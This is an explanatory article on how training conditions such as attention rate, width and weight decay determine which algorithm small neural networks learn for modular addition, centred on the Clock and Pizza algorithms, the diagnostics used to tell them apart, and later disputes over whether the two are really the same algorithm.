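# Training conditions that determine which algorithm a neural network learns

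## What a network's algorithm is and what training can change

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the formula turns inputs into the right outputs. Nobody specifies in advance the procedure the network will use to do this. It forms during training, and two networks that learn the same task with the same perfect score can use different procedures. Which one forms depends on training conditions such as the network's size, the amount of data and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Researchers have begun to map this dependence for small networks and simple tasks.

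### Weights, algorithm and function

Adding hours on a clock face is addition modulo 12. For example, two hours after eleven o'clock is one o'clock. A table with 12 × 12 = 144 entries holds every case. Researchers usually train networks on the same task with a prime number in place of 12, such as 59 or 97.

The *function* of a network is the mapping from inputs to outputs that it computes. A network that returns the right hour for all 144 pairs has the clock table as its function. The *algorithm* is the sequence of intermediate quantities and operations by which the network gets from a pair of hours to an answer. A person could fill in the table by reciting the 144 entries from memory, by adding the two numbers and subtracting 12 whenever the result exceeds 12, or by turning each hour into an angle at 30 degrees per hour, adding the angles and reading the hour off the dial. Someone who saw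 only the filled-in table could not tell which method had produced it. The *weights* are the stored numbers that determine which algorithm the network carries out.

A network for clock addition gives a score, or logit, to every possible hour, and its answer is the hour with the highest score. Two networks that agree on every answer count as computing the same function, even if their scores differ. The pattern in their scores is useful evidence about the algorithm.

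Networks with different weights can compute the same function. A typical artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds a constant, replaces the result by zero if it is negative (a rule called ReLU) and passes it on through its outgoing weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) lists two changes that never affect the function. One is to reorder the neurons in a layer. The other is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Hardly anyone would say that either change gives the network a new algorithm.

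*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer networks without ReLU, in which the hidden activity can change greatly while the output stays the same. The output is y = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and h = W₁x is the activity of the hidden layer. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to Qh but leaves the output unchanged, because Q cancels. This gives enough freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights for which the hidden activity, plotted item by item, forms the shape of an elephant, while the network still gives the right outputs.

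These good weight settings also seem to be connected. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, independently trained two networks on addition modulo 97 and then searched for a path through weight space between them. Accuracy never fell below 99.85 percent along the path they found. They repeated this ten times with similar results, and conjecture that the good weights for this task form a single connected region.

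Networks that compute the same function can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59. With the same training examples, some learned to add angles (the Clock algorithm) and others to work from the midpoint between two points on a circle (the Pizza algorithm), and both kinds reached perfect accuracy. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether a string of bits so far contains an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100 percent accuracy. To see where each network kept the running tally, they replaced the activity of a few units with their activity on another input and checked whether the answer switched accordingly. The smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90 percent of the time had two units in 10 networks, three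 units in 19 networks and four units in one network. The networks therefore differ in the size of a *circuit*, a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. This need not be a difference in algorithm, but the networks' answers alone don't reveal it.

He and colleagues built a small network with loops and a plain chain of units that have exactly the same output probabilities for every input at a set delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording from a single interior unit can, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

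The training examples do not determine what a network will answer on pairs it never saw, and even the complete table of answers does not determine how the network computes them. Examining the network's internals helps, but may not fully identify its algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms matched the same network's internal states.

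### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. Their typical size is the *initialization scale*, and a number called the *seed* determines the random draw and the order of the data. The program then computes the *loss*, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the right ones, and its *gradient*, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. It takes a small step the opposite way and repeats this thousands of times. The *learning rate* η sets the length of the step. Most recipes add *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights at every step and so penalizes large ones. In its simplest form one step is

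new θ = θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient of the loss on the data and λ for the strength of the decay. This amounts to adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which is how Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, write it. Zhong and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 2, with a common optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into steps) called AdamW. In the usual implementation decay alone then takes 0.2 percent off every weight at each step, enough to halve it in about 350 steps. Their runs lasted 20,000. A weight stays large over such a run only if the data keep pushing it up.

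Researchers hold back part of the data to see whether a network has learned more than its training examples. Of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80 percent and kept the rest as *test data* (they write "validation"). A network has memorized if it gets only the training sums right, and generalized if it gets both sets right. Sometimes a network generalizes long after it memorizes, a delay called grokking. This can happen because, as Tian and colleagues point out, an example that the network already classifies correctly can still have a nonzero loss, so the weights keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100 percent.

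The set of weights with low loss depends on the network's architecture, the data and the loss itself, but Tian and colleagues stress that it does not depend on the optimizer or its settings. Changing the architecture or the data therefore changes which solutions exist, while changing the learning rate or initialization scale changes only which one the training run reaches. Weight decay also affects which solution the run reaches, but it ranks the solutions too, since it favours small weights. Braun and colleagues worked out the extreme case of that preference for their two-layer networks. If the sum of squared weights must be as small as possible, the training data determine the hidden activity completely, up to rotations and reflections. Real weight decay only pushes in that direction, and real networks have ReLUs, but a preference for small weights can still narrow the choice of internal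 procedure.

### What the parts of a transformer do

Many of the networks in this research are small transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A one-layer transformer for clock addition receives two symbols, a and b. It first looks up each symbol's embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the network's *width*. The *attention* layer then moves information between positions. At the position of b, it forms a weighted sum of transformed versions of both embeddings, with weights computed from the embeddings themselves. Next, the *MLP* layer (for multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately, applying a linear map, a ReLU and a second linear map. The attention and MLP layers each add their output to their input. A last linear map turns the final list into one score per hour.

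The attention layer can multiply something derived from a by something derived from b, because the input enters it twice, once in the proportions and once in the quantities that the layer mixes. The MLP can only add, scale and cut off at zero, which makes absolute values easy to compute and products hard. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the transformer could use attention's ability to multiply. They replaced the table of proportions M by αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a table filled with ones, and called α the attention rate. The transformer is an ordinary one at α = 1, while at α = 0 the attention layer adds the two embeddings regardless of what they contain, leaving the remaining computation to the MLP.

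### Mapping conditions to algorithms

The attention rate is a *selector*, a training condition whose value changes which algorithm the network learns. An *algorithmic phase* is a region of training conditions in which networks usually learn the same algorithm, and a *phase boundary* is the line or surface where the usual algorithm changes. Determining which side of a boundary a network is on requires a *diagnostic*, a number computed from the trained network that distinguishes one algorithm from another.

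Drawing a phase diagram is simple but takes a lot of computation. Researchers pick two selectors as axes, train a separate network at each of many points in the plane, label each network by its diagnostic and draw a line between the labels. Zhong and colleagues randomly sampled attention rates between 0 and 1 and widths between 32 and 512. One of their diagnostics measures whether the network's scores respond in the same way to both inputs, and the other measures how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. They set a cut-off for each and fitted the boundary by logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label at every point and places the line where that probability is one half. The boundary was almost straight, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to fall on the Clock side.

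The labels on such a diagram can describe a network's behaviour without identifying its algorithm. Pracher and colleagues trained about 7,500 networks on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and used training and test accuracy to sort the runs into memorizing, grokking, forgetting and non-fitting. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) had made early maps of this type in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, with 90 percent accuracy as the threshold. Both sets of labels describe behaviour. The line between memorizing and generalizing very likely separates two algorithms, but the line between prompt and delayed generalization may separate only faster from slower learning. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) came closer to labelling the algorithm in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers to predict sequences generated by Markov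 chains, a type of random process, and tested them partly by shuffling the input. If the predictions changed a lot, the network was using the order of the symbols and not just their frequencies.

The map also leaves out many runs. Zhong and colleagues dropped the minority of runs that fell below 100 percent test accuracy. Their main diagram then keeps only networks whose embeddings lie on circles, as they did in just 34 percent of the one-layer transformers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team has not been able to decipher what the remaining networks do. The clean boundary between Clock and Pizza therefore applies to only about a third of the outcomes. Other papers include the doubtful cases. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) shows each trained transformer as one box on its map, with boxes that have no clear reading in grey.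 *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives the share of runs that grok at each setting instead of a single label.

### How far the comparison with physics goes

The term "phase diagram" comes from diagrams like the one for water, which has temperature and pressure as axes and lines separating ice, liquid and vapour. In networks, as in water, a smooth change in an external condition brings an abrupt change in internal organization. Some of the theory applies the analogy literally. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) defines phases by whether the relative change of the input weights during training tends to zero, a finite value or infinity as the network's width tends to infinity.

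The comparison with phase transitions is loose in one respect, because only infinitely large systems have strictly sharp transitions. A glass of water is close enough to infinite, but a transformer of width 128 is not. Networks of that size shift steeply but gradually from one algorithm to another, and those near the boundary mix the two. Park and colleagues could reproduce their networks' predictions almost perfectly as a weighted blend of four simple algorithms, so describing such a network by a single algorithm leaves out the others.

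A more serious difference is that a network's label describes its state when training stops, whereas the phase of water at a given temperature and pressure is its equilibrium state. Pracher and colleagues stopped at 24,000 updates. In their theory, at weak decay, the learning rate needed to generalize within T updates is proportional to 1/(λT), so doubling the number of updates halves that learning rate. Longer training does not always move a network in one direction. When the training data contained a middling number of Markov chains, the networks of Park and colleagues first retrieved chains they had seen, then inferred the chain from the input alone, and then slowly returned to retrieval. Park and colleagues account for this by making training time one of the axes. Physical systems can also remain in metastable states, such as water that stays liquid below freezing. *Generalization performance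 of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) finds similar phases in networks, which are not the equilibrium but in which gradient descent easily gets stuck.

Chance also affects which algorithm a network learns, so training conditions do not determine the algorithm as fully as temperature and pressure determine the state of a glass of water. Zhong and colleagues extrapolated their boundary to a width of 1,024 with full attention and obtained a Pizza network there, but only "after several tries". Language models compared by He and colleagues differed only in the random seed, yet by a strict criterion some needed two attention heads (parallel units of the attention layer) for a certain task and others needed three.

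These maps raise the questions of what determines which algorithm a network learns and whether the pattern is regular enough to count as a law of deep learning. Philosophers disagree about what a law is, but a modest requirement is that the rule keeps holding when background conditions change over a stated range. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the same four phases appeared under a wide variety of changes to architecture and data, and that only a one-layer model failed to show all four. On a similar task, Park and colleagues found that the borders between phases moved a long way. Making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for one of the algorithms sixteenfold, and when each chain had only two states, that algorithm was almost never the one the network used. A rule about which phases appear might therefore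 hold widely, even though numerical values for their borders apply to only one set-up at a time.

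## Clock and pizza: two algorithms for modular addition

The map of attention rates and widths began with a comparison of two small transformers. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues trained Model A with an attention rate of 0 and Model B with an attention rate of 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered a transformer like Model B and found that it adds angles. Model A gave the same answers, but its pattern of scores didn't fit that procedure.

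### The Clock algorithm

To look for structure in the 59 embeddings, Zhong and colleagues computed their principal components, the directions along which they differ most. In the plane of a suitable pair of these directions, the embeddings of both networks form a circle. Up to rotation and scale, the number t sits at

(cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers run around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With k = 17, the numbers 0 and 1 are 17/59 of a turn apart, or about 104 degrees. Because 59 is prime, every k from 1 to 58 puts each of the 59 numbers at a different point on the circle. A network usually has several circles in different planes, each with its own frequency.

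The Clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b. By the addition rules of trigonometry,

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Every term on the right is a coordinate of a times a coordinate of b, so the network has to multiply its inputs, which the attention layer makes possible. It then scores each candidate answer c by multiplying these two results by cos wc and sin wc and adding, which gives

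Clock score = cos(w(a+b−c)).

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c.

### The Pizza algorithm

Model A's attention layer can only add the embeddings of a and b. Half their sum is the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The sum a+b determines which line through the centre the midpoint lies on, and the difference a−b determines how far along that line it is. On a clock face, 1 + 2, 0 + 3 and 11 + 4 all make 3, and their midpoints lie in the direction halfway between 1 and 2. The midpoint of 10 and 5, which also make 3, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc. To find the answer, the network must determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

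Since the two opposite slices stand for the same answer, the network must treat a point and its mirror image alike. Absolute values do this, and ReLU neurons can compute them, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Write t for the angle w(a+b)/2. The absolute value of the midpoint's first coordinate minus that of its second is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|).

The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two agree at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. At 22.5 degrees they are 0.54 and 0.71, and they never differ by more than 0.17. Since 2t = w(a+b), the subtraction yields approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b). The same steps with the axes turned by 45 degrees yield approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| sin w(a+b). This takes four absolute values, or eight ReLU neurons. The network can then score each c as the Clock does, and gets

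Pizza score ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric combination of the sines and cosines of two angles contains the cosine of half their difference, so the factor tends to appear whenever a network starts by adding the embeddings, whatever the details of its later layers. They therefore define the Pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores rather than by one exact circuit. A network could more simply take the absolute value of the midpoint's component along the line for c, but they seldom saw this, and it would produce a different pattern of scores.

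### Why one circle is not enough

The extra factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it shrinks the right answer's lead over the others.

Take a = 0 and b = 29, whose sum is 29. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 at every frequency, while the Pizza gives it |cos(29πk/59)| at frequency k. This is about 0.03 at k = 1, because 0 and 29 lie almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. At k = 17 it is about 0.44. At k = 1, the right answer leads the wrong answers 28 and 30 by 0.0057 under the Clock but by only 0.00015 under the Pizza, and small errors elsewhere in the network can easily erase a lead of 0.00015.

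If two points are exactly opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't identify their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10 have the same midpoint. With 59 numbers no two points are exactly opposite, but on any one circle some pairs come close. These pairs differ between circles of different frequencies, so using several circles can compensate for the weak pairs on each. The three main circles in Model A have k = 17, 3 and 44. For 0 + 29, they contribute about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, respectively, to the score of the right answer.

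Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing everything from the trained embeddings except some of the circles. With one circle, Model A got 32.8 percent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b. With three circles, Model A got 91.4 percent right and Model B got 100 percent. The Pizza formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation in Model A's scores for each isolated circle, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

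Model A also had three smaller circles, each with double the frequency of a main one. Doubling w in the midpoint formula gives cos(w(a−b)) · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)), which already contains the full angle w(a+b), so no absolute value is necessary. The network scores c from this midpoint with a minus sign:

score from the companion circle = −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

For opposite points, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the companion circle gives the right answer full support where the main circle gives almost none. For 0 + 29 and k = 1, that support is 0.999. When a and b are equal, the companion circle counts against the right answer, so it helps only if it has less weight than the main circle. This formula explained over 97 percent of the variation in the scores from each companion circle. However, the companion circles hardly mattered in the finished Model A, which still got 99.7 percent of sums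 right without them. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early to compensate where the main circles give little support, and that weight decay later prunes them. In a similar network after only 600 training steps, removing a companion circle cut accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent.

### Two diagnostics

The two diagnostics behind the phase diagram turn consequences of the Clock and Pizza formulas into numbers.

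*Gradient symmetricity* measures whether the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. For inputs a and b, let Q be the score of a candidate answer c. The gradient of Q with respect to an input's embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises Q fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for a and b, averaged over 100 random triples (a, b, c). It is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way.

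A network that uses only the sum of the embeddings must have a gradient symmetricity of 1. Model A probably falls slightly short of 1 because a transformer also adds the embedding of b to the output of its attention layer. For the Clock formula, the two gradients point at angles w(c−b) and w(c−a), so the cosine between them is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's gradient symmetricity is well above zero, so it is only roughly a Clock by this measure.

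*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the right answer depends on a−b. Let L(a,b) be that score. Then

distance irrelevance = (standard deviation of L among pairs with the same a−b, averaged over all 59 differences) ÷ (standard deviation of L over all pairs).

Under the Pizza formula, all pairs with the same difference have the same L, so the ratio is 0. Under the Clock formula, L is always 1, so both standard deviations are zero and the ratio is undefined. In practice, the scores of a Clock network still vary somewhat, and the ratio is high as long as this variation depends little on a−b. A high ratio therefore shows that the Pizza factor is absent or weak, but not that the network multiplies. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in Model B, the right answer's score varied with a+b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. They suspect that the last step, turning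 an angle into scores, is imperfect.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (attention rate 0) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Model B (attention rate 1) | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Pizza network of width 1,024 (attention rate 1) | 99.5% | 0.156 |

When the diagnostics disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. Their networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1.

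### Attention rate and width

Zhong and colleagues trained networks that vary in both attention rate and width, as well as a set of one-layer transformers with a fixed width of 128 that vary only in attention rate. The diagrams include only networks whose embeddings were circular enough. To measure this, they calculated how much of each of the first four principal components consists of a single wave across the numbers 0 to 58, and required an average of at least 99.5 percent. Models A and B both average about 99.8 percent.

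The cut-offs between the two algorithms are 98 percent for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. The 0.6 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since *The Clock and the Pizza* also gives typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock. A network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 counts as a Pizza by the cut-off but as a Clock by the typical range.

At width 128, the networks learn Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones. For wider networks, the change happens at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the attention layer and the linear layers compete. A high attention rate gives more influence to the attention layer, which can multiply. Extra width helps the linear layers more, because their outputs become longer vectors while each attention weight remains a single number.

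This explanation fits the data, but the embeddings, attention heads and MLP all grow together in this experiment, so the diagram doesn't show which of them moves the boundary. At embedding width d, these transformers have four attention heads of d/4 dimensions each and an MLP layer with 4d neurons. Varying the number of MLP neurons at a fixed embedding width would be a more direct test.

Zhong and colleagues found a very similar change of algorithm when they replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function, when they gave the two inputs separate embeddings, and when they added an equals sign to the input. They could not filter the results of the last two experiments by circularity because their definition of it did not apply. They kept the modulus, the share of training data and the weight decay the same in the main experiments, so the diagram doesn't show how the boundary depends on them.

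Training time also matters. In a transformer trained with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually disappeared. At least some networks that end up closer to the Clock therefore pass through a Pizza-like stage, and they might be classified differently if training stopped earlier.

### Hybrids and networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network near the boundary could use some of its circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They call these networks "possibly hybrid" but did not reverse-engineer one to check.

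The main diagram leaves out networks without circular embeddings, which were the majority, especially among deeper networks. The share with circular embeddings was 34.31 percent with one layer, and 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 percent with two, three and four layers at width 128. Some of the rest had embeddings that lie along a line, and others had embeddings that form looping curves in three dimensions. Non-circular networks were more common at low attention rates, so the diagram excludes more runs from the Pizza end of the scale than from the Clock end.

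The two thirds of one-layer networks that fail the criterion may include ordinary Clocks and Pizzas with slightly irregular circles, along with networks that do something else entirely. The criterion is so strict that a network with three perfect components and a fourth that is 97 percent a single wave fails, because its average is only 99.25 percent. With the filter off, the diagram of one-layer networks is noisier.

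Other design choices besides attention also matter. In a side experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with no attention layer. Among networks that added the two embeddings, those with two hidden layers were more Pizza-like than those with one. Networks that concatenated the embeddings instead had very high distance irrelevance and were more often non-circular. One circular network of this type had a pattern of scores similar, but not identical, to a Clock's. How a network first combines its inputs can thus affect which algorithm it learns as much as the attention rate does.

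### How the MLP layer doubles the angle

A ReLU layer can use the difference |cos t| − |sin t| to turn the angle w(a+b)/2 into w(a+b), but trained networks use many more than eight neurons to do it. Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons serving the first circle of one network without attention. Their combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the angle. This confirmed that the layer doubles angles but did not explain why those particular 44 sets of weights do so.

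Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained one-layer transformers with constant attention (attention rate 1 in their paper, which reverses the original scale) and studied one in detail. Each of its 512 MLP neurons responds mainly to a single frequency and has a preferred direction on the circle, given by an angle φ. The corresponding angle in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly 2φ.

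With this pattern, a neuron's contribution to the score of c is proportional to ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ). The angles φ of the neurons at one frequency are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the contributions is therefore like adding the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, the usual way of approximating an integral, with one rectangle per neuron. The integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

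The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| comes out of the integral because it scales all neurons of that frequency equally, and the result is the Pizza score. The eight-neuron recipe approximates this integral with eight rectangles, one every 45 degrees.

To test how well this describes the trained weights, Yip and colleagues compared the network's sum with the exact integral for each of its four frequencies. The error was 3 to 5 percent of the integral's typical size. They also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on all 3,481 input pairs. This limit was 48 to 70 percent, much higher than the true error but below the 100 percent at which it would be uninformative. In 100 of 151 networks trained with different seeds, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, except for neurons that mainly add a constant. Among those 100 networks,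 the measured errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the combinations of network and frequency. The account thus covers most but not all networks of this type.

Yip and colleagues also fitted the two formulas to the complete scores of their main network. The Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variation and the Pizza formula 86 percent, even though this network has constant attention and computes by the midpoint. This happens because ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2, and the two halves contribute differently to the scores. The scores from the absolute-value half fit the Pizza formula at 99 percent and the Clock at 85. The other half adds a weaker signal at double the main frequency, equal to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) up to a constant.

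This is the same formula as the companion circle's. The weak signal fills in the scores of nearly opposite pairs, which removes much of the dependence on a−b that identifies a Pizza. In about 84 percent of neurons in the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency was double the main one. Model A's companions, by contrast, had become nearly irrelevant by the end of training. One possible reason for the difference is that Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, far below the 2 used in the 2023 experiments, so their training pruned less.

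### How well the diagnostics hold up

A good fit to one formula is weak evidence because the two formulas overlap. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from a pure Pizza formula and found that the Clock formula explained 81 percent of the variation in those scores, and vice versa. The 75 percent that the Clock formula reached on Model A's isolated circles is therefore not evidence that Model A partly used the Clock algorithm. A better test is how much explained variation the Pizza formula adds to a fit that already includes the Clock formula. It added 19 percentage points for the artificial Pizza scores and at most 0.12 for the networks that Sager and colleagues trained.

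Those networks, trained on addition modulo 31, receive the two inputs side by side and have no attention layer. Their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, higher than Model B's. These values rule out the Pizza algorithm and confirm that a network can score as a Clock on this diagnostic without using attention to multiply.

The diagnostics have more trouble separating the two ends of the attention scale, the task Zhong and colleagues designed them for. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, computed gradient symmetricity for all of the roughly 205,000 triples instead of a sample of 100. Networks with attention rates of 0 and 1 overlapped substantially on both diagnostics, though gradient symmetricity separated them better. On a measure of the distance between two distributions, which is zero if they are identical,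 the two groups were 0.77 apart in gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance. The paper's text describes the two architectures as very close under all metrics, but the accompanying table grades the 0.77 as an extremely strong difference.

The overlap does not by itself refute the 2023 diagram. Some overlap is expected because a network with an attention rate of 1 can learn the Clock but does not have to, as the network of width 1,024 that learned the Pizza shows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained under different conditions, with 90 percent of the sums as training data, a different form of weight penalty, and separate learning rates for the two architectures. Any of these differences could shift the boundary, which the 2023 experiments located for only one training recipe.

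Their main objection is that networks at both ends of the scale run the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that neurons in the original Model A respond to evenly spaced groups of numbers, as neurons in a Clock network do.

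## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

Deciding whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm requires a rule for when two algorithms are the same, no matter how many networks are trained. Drawing a phase diagram of algorithms also requires such a rule. Researchers have compared networks by their answers, by the formula their scores follow, by the geometry of their hidden layers, and by the general plan behind their detailed steps. Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm under some of these rules but not others.

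### Same answers and same scores

Comparing answers is too coarse, because a network that had simply stored the table would then run the same algorithm as a Clock.

Zhong and colleagues compare networks by their output scores. In theory, this separates the two algorithms cleanly, but trained networks follow neither formula exactly. Different computations can also produce similar scores. The constant-attention network that Yip and colleagues analyzed would count as a Clock by this rule, even though it works from the midpoint.

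Intervening on a network is more informative than fitting a formula to it. When Zhong and colleagues cut each model's embeddings down to a single circle, Model A failed at certain differences a−b, but Model B's accuracy did not vary with a−b. A good fit to either formula could hide this difference.

### Same geometry inside the network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the first hidden layer of the MLP, where a Clock and a Pizza should already differ. They rely on a regularity called the *simple neuron*. Before the ReLU, a neuron in this layer computes approximately

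cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), with w = 2πf/n,

where n is the modulus, f the neuron's frequency, and φ and φ′ shift the two waves. The neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and multiplies nothing.

Take all the neurons that share a frequency. For each pair (a, b), their values together give one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons, and the 3,481 pairs give a cloud of points. The addition rules of trigonometry turn each neuron's value into

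cos φ cos wa − sin φ sin wa + cos φ′ cos wb − sin φ′ sin wb.

If φ and φ′ vary independently from neuron to neuron, the cloud depends on all four quantities cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each input. If φ equals φ′ in every neuron, the cloud depends only on the sums cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the cloud is the Pizza's disc. A Clock would put all pairs with the same sum a + b at one point on a circle, which happens in neither case.

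Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the original Models A and B. In both, two principal components explained more than 99 percent of the variation within a group of neurons that share a frequency, so the supposed Clock also has a disc in its first layer. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side needed four components of about equal weight, as expected for a torus.

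They also trained 703 networks of each type and recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most. When φ = φ′, that pair has a = b. By the distance measure they also applied to the 2023 diagnostics, networks with constant attention were 0.034 from those with ordinary attention, and both were between 0.17 and 0.20 from networks that received the embeddings side by side. The gap between the two kinds of attention is small but statistically significant, and the recorded pairs were further from a = b under ordinary attention.

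Counting holes gave a similar result. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. In 100 networks of each kind with one, two and three layers, both kinds of attention mostly produced discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. The method can miss a small hole, so some of the discs in later layers were probably circles.

By this rule, Clock and Pizza transformers are nearly the same at the first hidden layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the 2023 Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", but their theorem alone does not establish this. It assumes simple neurons, and a wave in a plus a wave in b cannot contain the products that define a Clock. Because the assumption already excludes the Clock, the conclusion depends on how well simple neurons describe trained networks. They fit well but not perfectly.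 In networks with full attention, a few first-layer neurons also carry a wave in a+b, which suggests that the attention layer does some multiplying.

### Approximate cosets

The same group, which includes Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, had argued for a more abstract kind of sameness in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. That paper starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old method for splitting modular arithmetic into smaller problems.

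On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 10 = 7. The inputs leave remainders 0 and 1 when divided by 3, so the answer leaves remainder 1 and must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. They leave remainders 1 and 2 when divided by 4, so the answer leaves remainder 3 and must be 3, 7 or 11. Only 7 is in both sets. Evenly spaced sets like these are called *cosets*, and the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that they have exactly one element in common whenever the divisors share no factor and multiply to the modulus.

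The method fails for 59 because 59 is prime and has no smaller divisor except 1. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use a looser version with *approximate cosets*, sets whose members a neuron responds to similarly but not identically. For example, on the 12-hour clock, the wave cos(2π · 5t/12) has frequency 5, which shares no factor with 12. The wave equals 1 only at t = 0, 0.87 at 5 and 7, 0.5 at 2 and 10, and 0 at 3 and 9, and it is negative elsewhere. Its value falls as the number of steps of five, forwards or backwards, from 0 increases. An approximate coset is a run of hours separated by such steps, such as {2, 7, 0, 5, 10}.

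The step length d is the number whose product with the frequency leaves remainder 1 when divided by the modulus. Here d is 5, since 5 × 5 = 25 = 2 × 12 + 1. If the frequency and the modulus share a factor, we divide both by it first, and the hours that then coincide form an exact coset. Model A's third circle has frequency 44, which gives the same cosine wave as 59 − 44 = 15. Since 15 × 4 = 60 = 59 + 1, its step is 4, and a neuron of this frequency that responds strongly to a number t responds almost as strongly to t − 4 and t + 4.

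In the model of McCracken and colleagues, a neuron has a preferred value s for a and s′ for b, and its output weights favour the answer s + s′. It responds strongly when a and b are each within a few steps of their preferred values, and raises the scores of answers within a few steps of s + s′. Together, neurons with the same frequency but different preferred values give each answer a score that depends only on its distance from the correct answer.

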